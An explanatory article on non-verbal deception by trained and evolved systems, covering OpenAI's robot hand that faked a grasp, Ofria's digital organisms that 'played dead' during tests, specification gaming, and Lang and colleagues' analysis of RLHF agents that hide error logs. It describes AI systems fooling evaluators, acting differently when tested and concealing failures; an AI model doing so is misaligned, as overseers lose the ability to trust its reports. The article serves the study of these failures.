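# Deception without words in evolved and trained systems: the robot hand that faked a grasp and the digital organisms that played dead

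## How a system can mislead without speaking

Non-verbal deception means misleading another party through movement, posture or the arrangement of things, without stating anything. People do it, and biologists describe it in animals. Researchers have reported behaviour that looks much like it in computer programs they trained or evolved, and two of their reports have become standard examples in writing about AI safety.

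OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot trained to grasp an object. People watched pairs of short video clips of the robot and picked the better clip, and a learning algorithm adjusted the robot's behaviour to suit their choices. The robot ended up placing its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes from people who run evolution inside computers, describes the digital organisms that played dead. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of self-replicating programs from evolving to replicate faster, so he tested each new mutant in isolation and removed any that replicated faster than its parent. The programs evolved to stop replicating whenever they received the test's inputs,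 while their replication rates kept rising in the ordinary environment.

In both cases, someone drew a wrong conclusion from what the system did. Nobody programmed the hand to hide anything, and nobody has suggested that Ofria's organisms held beliefs about him. One could blame both episodes on the people involved, because the raters misjudged depth on a flat screen and Ofria built a test that differed from the programs' usual environment in a way they could respond to. But unlike ordinary slips, these errors kept the behaviour going. It is therefore hard to say whether a false appearance produced by selection or training counts as deception or only as the evaluator's error. "False appearance" here means an observable state that leads an evaluator to a wrong conclusion, whether or not the system deceived anyone.

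### Selection on what the evaluator observes

Both systems came from a process that produces variants, scores them on something observable, and keeps or strengthens the high scorers. The evaluator is whatever scores or selects the variants, whether a person comparing two video clips or an automatic test.

Evolution is the more familiar process. Lehman and colleagues use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's list of its requirements, which are replication, variation and differences in fitness, so it does not need DNA. A computer can copy a data structure, change a few entries at random, and apply a rule to decide which copies get copied again. Often the rule is a fitness function, a formula the researcher writes to rank the variants, much as a horse breeder ranks horses by speed. In other experiments there is no formula, and the programs compete for memory or processor time. Ofria's organisms competed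 this way, with his test as an added filter.

Reinforcement learning usually trains a single learner rather than a population. The learner acts, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought more of it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the Lehman collection, gives the example of a household robot that earns positive reward for actions that bring a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. Training changes the policy, the rule that maps the system's situation to its actions. When people say that the robot hand "learned" to hover, they mean that training altered its policy until hovering became likely.

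The resemblance between the two processes is more than a loose analogy. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) sets them side by side as feedback loops: fitter strategies are more likely to spread in the next generation, and actions with a higher expected reward become more probable at the next update. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) goes further and presents a theorem that Börgers and Sarin published in 1997, which connects a simple learning rule with the standard equation of evolutionary game theory. As the size of each update shrinks towards zero, the learning rule turns into that equation, known as the replicator equation:

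$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar{f})$$

Here $x_i$ is the share of variant $i$ in the population (or the probability of action $i$ in the learner), $f_i$ is its score, and $\bar{f}$ is the average score. Anything that scores above average becomes more common. The match is exact only for certain learning rules and only in the limit. The training that produced the hand was much messier, but the equation still shows something that holds for it.

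Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hand hovers in front of the object in 10% of its attempts and fumbles at a real grasp in the other 90%, and that the evaluator gives hovering 0.8 and fumbling 0.2. The average score is 0.26. Hovering scores above average, so its share of attempts grows, initially at a rate of 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.26) = 0.054 per unit of time, and fumbling's share shrinks at the same rate. The calculation doesn't include whether the hand is holding anything, so a real grip matters only if it changes the score.

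According to a general rule from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, selection favours a pattern inside an AI system "to the extent that it leads to behaviors that cause its selection". The rule is nearly circular, but it is useful because it leaves out the designer's wishes, which affect the outcome only through the score.

Behaviour that scores well on the measure a designer set but fails at what the designer wanted is usually called specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) had collected around 60 examples when they wrote *Specification gaming*. In one, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm instead flipped the red block over, which put the bottom face on top. Krakovna and colleagues attribute such results to the specification, and they point out that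 the flipped block is a success for someone who only wants to know whether a learning algorithm can maximise a given reward.

The term "specification gaming" is still in use, though its meaning has shifted slightly. "Reward hacking" is a near-synonym. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) associates reward hacking with exploits that a model learns during training, and studies specification gaming in models after deployment.

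Krakovna and colleagues list the robot hand as an example of specification gaming, and it fits their definition. The flipped Lego block also fits, though nobody was misled about the block's position. In their everyday example, a student copies homework, and a teacher who gives credit for the answers may well believe that the student has learned the material. Since the term covers all of these cases, calling something specification gaming does not establish whether it involves deception.

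### A poor measure, a mistake and a false appearance

The clearest contrast with the hand is a set of virtual creatures that the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved in 1994. Each was built from jointed blocks and had a small neural network that drove its joints. Sims typically used populations of 300 and let the best fifth survive each round. For movement on land, he scored creatures by their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds, hoping they would evolve limbs or snake-like motion. According to Lehman and colleagues, his early attempts produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over. Falling converted their potential energy into speed, and some somersaulted to extend the motion. Sims dealt with this by making every creature settle before scoring began.

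The falling creatures gave nobody a false belief. They moved at the speed the simulator recorded, and anyone watching could see how. Sims's measure left out a condition he took for granted, that the creature should propel itself. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims offers outtakes from the project that show "unexpected methods of cheating". The word comes naturally, but for the falling creatures it doesn't mean that anyone was deceived.

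A later researcher, Krcah, went through much the same thing twice. He bred creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into towers that stood still. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground, and some creatures improved nearly tenfold. These had a head made of a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground, toppled head first, and swung the foot high into the air. Krcah was puzzled by the scores alone and found the explanation by watching the creatures.

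Dharna and colleagues observe that when a formula goes wrong in this way, it is tempting to have a person judge the system's success instead. OpenAI's raters did this for the robot hand, and they were misled by what they saw, even though watching the jumping creatures had exposed their trick.

An everyday case of a poor measure would be a cannery that pays its growers by weight, regardless of flavour, and gets large, watery tomatoes. The scale is accurate, and the cannery's buyer believes nothing false about the weight.

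An evaluator's mistake is different from a misleading appearance. Suppose a shopper picks out green tomatoes because the evening sun makes them look red. Her error explains the purchase but not the light, which would have been the same if she had looked more carefully. Raters also make mistakes, such as misreading a clip or pressing the wrong key, but mistakes that affect good and bad clips at random do not push the policy in any particular direction.

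Suppose one stall in the market has a red awning, which the seller may have bought to keep off the rain. Tomatoes under it look riper than they are, so the stall sells out. The seller buys the same awning the next year, and the neighbours copy it. After a few summers, red awnings cover the market. Any explanation of why they are there has to include the shoppers' mistake, even if no seller ever worked out why the awnings increase sales. The robot hand and the digital organisms seem to follow the same pattern, in which a false appearance persists because the evaluator is mistaken.

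*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) illustrates the same difference with a thought experiment about a machine that flips two coins. One coin decides whether the machine will trade on inside information, and the other decides whether it will admit to doing so. In a quarter of all runs, the machine trades and does not admit it, which looks like a cover-up. But the coins are independent, and nothing in the machine favours concealment for its effect on anyone. Shkolnikov concludes that a deceitful-looking output is not enough to establish a deceitful mechanism. The awning differs from the coins because its misleading effect played a part in its history.

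One can sort cases by asking whether an evaluator's judgement would change if they applied the same standard with a complete view. Sims's falling creatures would keep their scores, because the standard was speed and the speed was real. A rater who still wanted a grasp but could see the hand from every side would stop preferring the clips in which it hovers, and training would stop favouring that behaviour.

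Ofria's organisms are harder to classify. His test measured their replication rate correctly, since they really did stop replicating in the test environment. The false assumption was that they replicated at the same rate elsewhere, and one could call the test a poor measure because it omitted the environment Ofria cared about. Still, an evaluator who compared replication rates where the organisms actually lived would have removed them, and Ofria's eventual fix did more or less that. This makes them more like the hand than the falling creatures. But grouping them with the hand requires saying who was mistaken. The candidates are an automatic rule, which has no beliefs in any ordinary sense, and Ofria himself, who by Lehman and colleagues' account was surprised and confused when the rates began to climb.

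### Misleading by action

Deception does not require words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) separates lying, which on the traditional definition requires a statement, from deceiving, which does not. A man who fakes a limp can deceive people who see him walk, but he isn't lying, because he states nothing. The entry repeats Kant's example of a person who packs a bag as though for a holiday in order to catch a thief. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) gives dummies and feints in sport as examples of deception without words.

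A footballer can mislead a defender by dropping a shoulder to the left and then running right. Defenders watch shoulders because a player who drops one usually runs to that side. A faked limp is misleading because most people who limp are hurt. The robot hand misled its raters in the same way, since a gripper that appears on screen to close over an object is normally holding it, and this one was not. The footballer intends to fool the defender, however, and it is an open question whether anything comparable to that intention explains the position of the hand.

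Definitions of deception differ on whether it requires intent. Under intentional definitions, to deceive is to deliberately cause a false belief that one does not hold oneself. Under functional definitions, a system deceives when it misleads another because selection or reinforcement favoured that kind of behaviour for its misleading effect, whether or not the system intends to mislead.

Suppose there are many of Shkolnikov's coin machines, in which one coin determines whether the machine trades and a second whether it admits to the trade. An auditor who cannot see the trades scraps every machine that admits to one and copies the survivors with slightly altered coins. Among the machines that still trade, the second coin drifts towards silence, because silence leaves the auditor believing that no trade took place. In Shkolnikov's view, biased coins do not make a system intentionally deceitful,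 but by the functional definition the machines that trade and keep silent deceive the auditor.

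## The robot hand that seemed to grasp

The hand came from a 2017 project by OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They wanted to train systems on goals that people can recognise more easily than they can write down. Their main example was a simulated robot doing a backflip. OpenAI researchers spent two hours writing a formula for the flip, but the result was clumsier than the flip the robot learned from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in under an hour.

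### How comparisons become a reward

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the method in detail. The policy starts out acting at random in a simulator. A rater compares two clips, each one or two seconds long, and can pick one, declare a tie or say that she can't tell. Contractors did much of this work, averaging three to five seconds per pair.

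Nobody could rate everything this way. In the backflip run, the simulated robot went through about 70 hours of experience. According to Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the work, a person has to review only around 0.1% of the behaviour. For the rest, a reward model stands in for the rater. This is a neural network that takes the observation $o_t$ and the action $a_t$ at each moment and puts out a number $\hat{r}$, the predicted reward. Adding up these numbers gives each clip a total, and the two totals give the probability that the rater will prefer clip 1 to clip 2:

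$$\hat{P}\left[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2\right] = \frac{\exp\sum\hat{r}(o_t^1, a_t^1)}{\exp\sum\hat{r}(o_t^1, a_t^1) + \exp\sum\hat{r}(o_t^2, a_t^2)}$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the totals. Equal totals give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings used in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how likely each is to win.

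The formula predicts choices from rewards, but the computer has only the raters' choices and must infer the rewards from them. It adjusts the network to make those choices as probable as possible, which means reducing the cross-entropy loss. For each comparison, this loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. A choice given a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the loss, and one given 95% adds 0.05. A tie counts as half a choice for each clip, which pulls their total predicted rewards closer together. The computer discards comparisons that raters marked "can't tell".

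A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then changes the policy so that it collects more predicted reward. The new behaviour supplies new clips for people to compare. To choose which pairs to send to raters, Christiano and colleagues usually trained three reward models on different random samples of the same human choices, then picked the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. Acting, rating and fitting all run at the same time until training ends.

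### A hovering clip goes through the loop

As an invented example, suppose the hand has just started training and mostly misses the ball. A rater compares two clips, one in which the hand happens to drift between the camera and the ball, and another in which it waves to one side. The rater mistakes the first for a grasp and picks it. The reward model had given both clips the same total reward, so fitting it to the rater's choice raises the total for the hovering clip and lowers the total for the waving clip.

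One choice among several hundred has little effect by itself. But when the hovering clip's score rises, the reward model also gives higher scores to similar positions that no rater has seen. The policy shifts towards those positions, so more of the new clips show the hand in front of the ball. The rater watches them from the same angle and makes the same mistake. If raters prefer hovering to fumbling in 80% of such comparisons, the formula fits best when hovering scores ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, higher than fumbling.

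Christiano and colleagues did allow for human error by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. In the invented example, this allowance makes things slightly worse. If a tenth of the answers are random, the others must favour hovering by 5 to 1 rather than 4 to 1, and the fitted lead grows to ln 5, or about 1.61. The allowance is meant for random errors, whereas an error from the camera angle recurs in the same direction, and the reward model cannot distinguish it from a real preference. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for this kind of training, uses the same formula and includes a warning that leaving out a rater's systematic bias could lead to poor inferences about her preferences.

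If the hand did manage a real grasp, the rater might compare a clip of it with a clip of hovering, see no difference, and call it a tie. The fitting step would then move the two clips' totals closer together, so the real grasp would get no extra reward. Hovering is presumably easier to find by trial and error, which could explain why the policy settled on it, though OpenAI did not report whether the hand ever grasped anything during that training.

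The method for choosing clips doesn't help much either. It selects pairs on which the reward models' predictions differ, but models trained on the same mistaken choices will tend to make similar predictions about hovering. As the models come to share the error more consistently, a rater is less likely to see it again.

Leike and colleagues describe a different failure of the same method in the video game Pong. If people stopped giving feedback early in training, the policy could end up hitting the ball back and forth indefinitely instead of trying to win points, because the reward model had overestimated the reward in situations that nobody had rated. Further comparisons could have corrected its predictions of what raters wanted. The hand's reward model, however, may have predicted the raters' choices very well, in which case more comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced the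 fake grasp. Krakovna and colleagues recommend additional feedback as a remedy for inaccurate reward models. This remedy suits Pong better than the hand, unless the raters also get a better view.

### Depth on a flat screen

A simple calculation shows how the raters could make this mistake. The figures are illustrative and do not come from OpenAI.

Suppose a ball 10 cm wide is 2 m from the camera. An object's width on the screen depends on its real width divided by its distance, which for the ball is 0.10/2 = 0.05. A gripper with an 8 cm opening, 1.6 m from the camera, has the same ratio (0.08/1.6 = 0.05), so its fingers appear to frame the ball exactly. But they are 40 cm in front of it, and their opening is 2 cm too narrow to fit around it. A larger gripper that did surround the ball, with a 10 cm opening at 2 m, would also have a ratio of 0.05. The gap between the fingers in one flat view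 therefore cannot show whether the gripper surrounds the ball or hovers in front of it.

A person in the room could step sideways to see whether the gripper was holding the ball. If the camera moved 20 cm to the left, the gripper would shift across the picture by 0.2/1.6 = 0.125 and the ball by 0.2/2 = 0.1. The difference of 0.025 is half the width of the ball on the screen, so the ball would appear to slip out from between the fingers. A still picture also contains clues. For instance, the fingers would look 25% thicker at 1.6 m than at 2 m, but a rater would need to know how thick they should look, and she has only a clip of a second or two to judge.

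OpenAI's researchers dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for raters to estimate depth. They don't explain how they placed the lines, but a line could help if it stood, say, 1.8 m from the camera, between the two possible positions of the gripper. At 1.6 m the gripper would hide part of the line, and at 2 m the line would hide part of the gripper. Once a rater can see this difference, her choices will train the robot not to hover. OpenAI doesn't mention any change to the learning algorithm.

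In other tasks, Christiano and colleagues had run into limits on what raters could see. The usual reward formulas for their simulated robots penalized large torques (strong twisting forces at the joints). They removed this penalty because a person watching a clip can't see torque. They also warned raters of a swinging pendulum to expect many "can't tells", because the pendulum was sometimes off the side of the screen. Those raters could tell when they were missing something. The hovering hand was more troublesome because the ball and the gripper were both in view, so the clip seemed to show everything the rater needed. If she thought she saw a grasp, she had no reason to answer "can't tell". Researchers call it partial observability when an evaluator sees only part of the state that matters, and later work has shown formally what training does under this condition.

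### What OpenAI documented

The original account of the hand consists of a few sentences and an animation in OpenAI's announcement, which Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray wrote. They were well placed to know what happened. Amodei told Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that OpenAI's safety team then consisted of himself and Christiano, with a third person about to join. But the announcement was a summary for general readers and doesn't include counts of raters, comparisons or training runs for the hand, so readers can't tell whether the hovering appeared in a single run or in every run.

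It is also unclear whether the people who mistook hovering for grasping were contractors working quickly or the researchers who had built the system. In the experiments Christiano and colleagues describe, contractors rated most of the standard robot tasks after reading a sentence or two about each, and the researchers themselves rated the backflip and a few other behaviours.

The animation shows the hand in its misleading position, but it also includes the white lines that OpenAI added as a remedy. The misled raters presumably saw the scene without those lines, so the trick may be easier to spot for someone watching the animation today.

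OpenAI's announcement also does not specify what the hand's networks took as input. Christiano and colleagues seem to have used measurements such as positions and velocities in the standard robot tasks, and images of the screen in the Atari games. If the hand's reward model received the positions of the hand and the ball, it had enough information to distinguish hovering from grasping, and it rewarded both because the raters did. If it received only the picture from the raters' camera, it may have been as unable to judge depth as they were. Hovering would have been rewarded in either case, but the input matters for deciding whether the policy was sensitive to the camera at all.

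The research paper that writers often cite for the hand doesn't mention it. Christiano and colleagues report on eight simulated robot tasks, seven Atari games and three novel behaviours, none of which involves grasping. The nearest is Reacher, in which a robot arm has to bring a green dot close to a red one. Neither the version they presented at the NIPS conference in 2017 nor DeepMind's announcement mentions the hand.

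Later statements by the people involved add little. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), a summary of a talk with him that July, covers the clip comparisons but does not mention the hand. Jan Leike and Shane Legg, who both worked on the 2017 paper, co-wrote Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 article on specification gaming. It includes an animation, credited to the 2017 paper, of a simulated hand hovering near a yellow sphere. There seems to be no fuller account from Amodei, Christiano or Ray.

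### From tricking to deceiving

The original account is so short that the choice of verb strongly affects how readers understand the case. OpenAI wrote that its system can produce "policies that trick the evaluators", and that the hand "only appeared to be grasping" the object. "Trick" suggests a purpose, but people also use the word for unintended effects, as when they say the light played tricks on them. "Only appeared to be grasping" describes just how the scene looked.

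Krakovna and colleagues wrote that the agent "learned to fool the human evaluator" by hovering. This could mean that training produced a behaviour that fooled people, which the training loop supports. It could also mean that the agent set out to learn how to fool people, just as "she learned to pick locks" suggests that she set out to learn that skill. The surrounding passage favours the first reading, since Krakovna and colleagues use the hand to illustrate how faulty human feedback can make a reward model inaccurate, but a reader who sees the sentence alone lacks that context.

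The abstract of Dharna and colleagues' 2026 collection mentions an anecdote about AI "bypassing human oversight on physical manipulation tasks", apparently a reference to the hand. The hand got its reward by winning the raters' approval, and without their choices training would not have pushed it in front of the ball. "Bypassing" is therefore a poor fit, because it suggests that oversight stood between the system and some other goal.

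In some looser versions of the story, the agent learned to deceive its evaluator, and in others it learned *that* people would reward it for putting its hand in front of the ball. The second wording implies that the policy had a belief about the raters, but OpenAI published no evidence of one. In Christiano and colleagues' method, the policy changes in response to a number from the reward model, and it would change in the same way if a faulty program had made the same choices as the raters.

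## Why training on partial views rewards looking good

The policy behind the robot hand responded only to predicted ratings, and the ratings depended on what people thought they saw. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what this kind of training favours in general when raters see only part of the state. It cites the report of the hand as an early, brief mention of the problem, but its own examples come from software. The method is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and companies use variants of it to train chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

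Earlier mathematical work on RLHF assumed that raters see everything. If they do, enough comparisons reveal how much they value each outcome, apart from a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. Lang and colleagues drop this assumption but keep most of the others.

### Actual and apparent return

An invented hand helps explain their quantities. Its policy is either to always hover in front of the ball or to always try to grasp it. Grasping succeeds in 60% of attempts. The rater values a successful grasp at 1 and anything else at 0. On her screen, a successful grasp and a hover look identical, but she can see when a grasp fails, perhaps because the ball rolls away. When the gripper appears to be holding the ball, she believes with probability 0.8 that it is.

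Lang and colleagues write $\vec{s}$ for a full sequence of states, which here means where the hand and the ball actually were throughout an attempt. The true return $G(\vec{s})$ is the total reward that this sequence deserves by the rater's own values. It is 1 for a successful grasp and 0 for a hover. The rater doesn't see $\vec{s}$, only a sequence of observations $O(\vec{s})$, in this case a video clip. Her belief $B$ gives a probability to each sequence of states that might lie behind the clip. The apparent return is the true return averaged over that belief:

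$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) = \sum_{\vec{s}'} B\big(\vec{s}' \mid O(\vec{s})\big)\, G(\vec{s}')$$

For a hover, this comes to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. A successful grasp also gets 0.8 because it produces the same clip, and a visible failure gets 0.

A policy $\pi$ produces many attempts, which may turn out differently, so we average over them. The average of $G$ is $J(\pi)$, which measures how well the policy does, and the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$ is $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$, which measures how well it seems to do to the rater.

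Training maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$ because the algorithm treats her choices as though she had seen the states themselves. In the model, her choices follow the same formula as in the hand's reward model, with apparent returns in place of predicted rewards and an extra constant for how consistent she is. If that constant equals 1, she prefers a hover to a visible failure in about 69% of comparisons, and the algorithm infers that hovering is worth 0.8 more than failing. With unlimited comparisons, it recovers $G_{\text{obs}}$ (up to a constant) instead of $G$. Reinforcement learning then searches for the policy with the highest average $G_{\text{obs}}$.

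The argument requires deterministic observations, meaning that the same states always produce the same clip. A simulator with a fixed camera should satisfy this. The argument also assumes a single rater whose values don't change. Lang and colleagues accept that real people don't choose as neatly as the formula implies, but they consider the formula an optimistic assumption and expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice.

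### A reliable hover beats an unreliable grasp

With these invented figures, the two policies compare as follows.

| | Hovering | Grasping |
|---|---|---|
| True average, $J$ | 0 | 0.6 |
| Apparent average, $J_{\text{obs}}$ | 0.8 | 0.48 |

Hovering gets an apparent score of 0.8 every time. Grasping gets 0.8 in 60% of attempts and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.48. Training therefore favours hovering, even though a hovering hand never holds the ball.

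A hover and a grasp produce clips that look the same, but hovering scores higher because it produces that clip more reliably. A more suspicious rater wouldn't change this. If she believed the clip showed a grasp with probability 0.1, hovering would still score 0.1 against 0.06 for grasping. A more skilful hand wouldn't be enough either, because one that succeeded 99% of the time would score 0.792 against 0.8 for hovering.

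Lang and colleagues use a small example with the same structure to show that changing how the rater chooses cannot always solve the problem. With the invented hand, no way of scoring the ambiguous clip makes trying to grasp the best policy. Hovering gets the highest average score if the rater scores the clip above a visible failure, and failing on purpose does if she scores it below.

The evaluator needs a better view. Suppose someone adds depth lines to the scene, as OpenAI did, and she then assigns a probability of 0.95 to a real grasp being a grasp and 0.05 to a hover being one. Grasping then has an apparent average of 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57, against 0.05 for hovering. Even if hovering still fooled her half the time, grasping would score higher, at 0.57 to 0.5.

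She could also judge correctly from the old view if she knew which policy she was watching. Lang and colleagues prove that $J_{\text{obs}}$ equals $J$ when the rater knows the policy and exactly how the environment works, and reasons perfectly from both. Such a rater would give the hovering hand 0, whatever its clips looked like. Lang and colleagues call these conditions unrealistic, but their main model is unrealistic in the other direction, because it holds the rater's belief fixed while the policy changes. The invented rater goes on thinking that 80% of these clips show a grasp long after none of them do, whereas a real person might become suspicious.

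### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The rater can err by thinking too well of an attempt or not well enough. Lang and colleagues define an overestimation error $E^+$ and an underestimation error $E^-$ for each sequence of states:

$$E^+ = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}} - G), \qquad E^- = \max(0,\; G - G_{\text{obs}})$$

A hover has an overestimation error of 0.8. A successful grasp has an underestimation error of 0.2, because the rater isn't sure of it and gives it only 0.8. Using a bar for a policy's average error, we get $\bar{E}^+ = 0.8$ and $\bar{E}^- = 0$ for hovering, and $\bar{E}^+ = 0$ and $\bar{E}^- = 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.12$ for grasping.

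The paper defines its two failure modes by comparing a policy with a reference policy, usually the one that is truly best by the rater's values. A policy shows **deceptive inflation** if its average overestimation error and its $J_{\text{obs}}$ are both higher than the reference policy's. Scott Emmons, a co-author, explained this in episode 33 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2024) by imagining himself as a child whose parents have told him to clean the house. He sweeps the dirt under the couch, so the house looks cleaner than it is.

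A policy shows **overjustification** if its average underestimation error and its true average $J$ are both lower than the reference policy's. Emmons's child now really cleans, but he keeps carrying the broom through the living room so his parents notice. They learn something true, but the cleaning takes longer and their television programme is interrupted. Filan compared this to costly signalling in economics, in which someone accepts a loss to prove a good quality. Emmons saw a difference, since here the loss falls on the parents.

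Theorem 4.5, the paper's central result, connects these definitions to training. It assumes that observations are deterministic, that the policy that looks best is not truly best, and that the truly best policy is not among those that look best. Under these assumptions, the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the truly best one.

The proof is short. Any difference between apparent and true return is either an overestimate or an underestimate, so for every policy

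$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi)$$

The policy that looks best has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly best policy, so the left side of the equation is larger for it. The right side must then be larger too, which requires more overestimation, less underestimation or both. More overestimation together with the higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ is called deceptive inflation, and less underestimation together with the lower $J$ is called overjustification.

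For the invented hand, the left side is 0.8 for hovering and −0.12 for grasping. The difference of 0.92 consists of 0.8 more overestimation and 0.12 less underestimation, so hovering meets both definitions. It clearly fits deceptive inflation, but "overjustification" is an odd name for it, because the hovering hand makes no extra effort to inform anyone. It avoids underestimation only because it has no successes to underestimate, so the formal definition of overjustification covers more than cases like the child with the broom.

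An overestimate doesn't by itself make a policy bad, which is partly why the definitions need a reference. In one of the paper's examples, the best available action looks better than it is because the rater may mistake its result for a more valuable one that the system can rarely reach. In another, training selects an action that is better than it looks but still not the best. In a third, an episode sometimes begins in a bad state that the policy didn't cause. The policy can collect an extra reward, which reveals the bad start, or skip the reward and leave the rater unsure how the episode began. If the start is bad enough, training favours skipping the reward.

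### Hidden errors and unwanted logs

Lang and colleagues also ran experiments on two simulated installation tasks in which the rater sees only a log file. In one, the agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics chips. It can log any errors or add a short command that discards them. The drivers alone bring a return of 1, and the drivers with CUDA bring 11. If the CUDA installation visibly fails, the return is −4. If it fails and the agent hides the error, the return is −4 − $r$, where $r$ is an extra penalty for hiding it.

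A hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping after the drivers. When the rater sees that log, she believes with probability $p_{\text{hide}}$ that it conceals a failure, so its apparent return is $1 - p_{\text{hide}}(5 + r)$. Hiding a failure pays if this is higher than the −4 for an open failure, which happens when

$$p_{\text{hide}} < \frac{5}{5 + r}$$

With $r = 1$, the threshold is 5/6, or about 83%. A rater who is 80% sure that the log conceals a failure would therefore still reward the agent for concealing it. Her suspicion lowers the score she gives the ambiguous log, but she scores a visible error message even lower. Even if a hidden failure were twice as bad as a visible one ($r = 5$), the agent would do better by logging its errors only if she were more than 50% sure.

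In the other task, the agent installs the programming language Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. With default settings, a successful NumPy installation produces no message, so the log looks the same as if the agent had skipped NumPy. The agent can also request a verbose log, which proves that the installation worked, but the rater prefers not to see one. If she tends to assume that silence means success, the agent does best by skipping NumPy, because a real attempt sometimes produces an error message and skipping never does. This is the same strategy as the hover. If she tends to doubt that silence means success, the agent does best by sending her the verbose log. When the installation works half the time and the penalty for verbosity is 1, the agent's best choice changes at the point where she considers it 30% likely that silence means success.

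Lang and colleagues simulated a rater whose beliefs they knew and gave the learning algorithm her exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of distinct sequences in a task. They fitted a reward model to these probabilities and computed the policy it scored highest. They then varied the rater's beliefs and the penalties. The CUDA results matched the predicted threshold in every setting, and the NumPy results did in all but four. The simulated rater was built to follow the model's assumptions, so these results confirm that the algebra holds in an actual learning procedure but provide no evidence about human raters.

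They then compared ordinary RLHF with a version that accounted for the rater's limited view by using her actual belief probabilities when inferring her values from her choices. The penalty $r$ was 1 throughout.

| Task and chance that installation works | Rater's belief about the ambiguous log | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF with the rater's beliefs included |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors |
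| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Tries CUDA with errors logged | Stops after the drivers (best) |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% quiet success | Skips NumPy | Installs with default log (best) |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% quiet success | Installs with verbose log | Installs with default log (best) |

Ordinary RLHF missed the best policy in all four cases, while the modified version found it in three. Lang and colleagues attributed one of those three results to luck because their theory did not guarantee it. That case was the CUDA task with a 10% chance of success.

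That case also shows how a suspicious rater can do harm. Stopping after the drivers is the better choice, with a return of 1. But the rater is 90% sure that a log ending there conceals a failure, and so values stopping at 1 − 0.9 × 6 = −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with the errors logged returns −2.5 on average, and the rater values it correctly. Ordinary RLHF therefore settles on attempting the installation, even though it fails nine times out of ten.

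### What a model of the rater's beliefs can and can't recover

In the CUDA task with a 50% chance of success, the agent hid errors even when the algorithm knew exactly what the rater believed. The invented hand has the same problem. Suppose the algorithm knows her 80% belief that the ambiguous clip shows a grasp, and infers from her choices that she values that clip at 0.8 more than a visible failure. She might value a grasp at 1 and a hover at 0. But she would make the same choices if she valued a hover at 4 and a grasp at 0, because 0.2 × 4 is also 0.8. More comparisons would not distinguish these possibilities. With the depth lines in place, a hover and a grasp produce different clips, and only the values 1 and 0 fit her choices.

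Lang and colleagues use "ambiguity" to mean whatever remains undetermined. The CUDA task has ambiguity because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so the rater's choices reveal only an average of the two. The NumPy task has no ambiguity, and the modified training found the best policy in both of its cases. They also prove that, without ambiguity, a small mistake about the rater's beliefs causes only a small mistake about her values.

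Specifying those beliefs is the harder problem in practice. The model assumes that the rater assigns a probability to every possible sequence of states. Lang and Forré (2025), who have used the model, call this unrealistic in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They instead suppose that people think in terms of a limited number of features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. They use OpenAI's hand to explain the aim. If the training system were given the information that a rater approved of a clip because she believed it showed a grasp, it could credit her approval to grasping and not to hovering. They also show that the system doesn't need her exact beliefs, as long as its model is flexible enough to represent every set of values and ratings compatible with them. They suggest building such a model from a large pretrained AI system, but leave this for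 others to test.

*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) mathematically traces a related kind of error from a wrong model of the environment, to wrong beliefs about the hidden state, to the reward a system learns from comparisons.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) objects more directly. It accepts the original result and restates it as a condition on the evaluator's error. A worse policy can look best only if that error favours it by at least as much as the policy loses in true return. (The invented hover loses 0.6, and the error favours it by 0.92.) But the paper argues that hand-specified belief models don't carry over to open-ended work by language models. In its experiments, training on visible outcomes alone rewarded conduct that a rater would not see, so Li,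 Liu and colleagues trained a second model to inspect the complete record of what the first one did.

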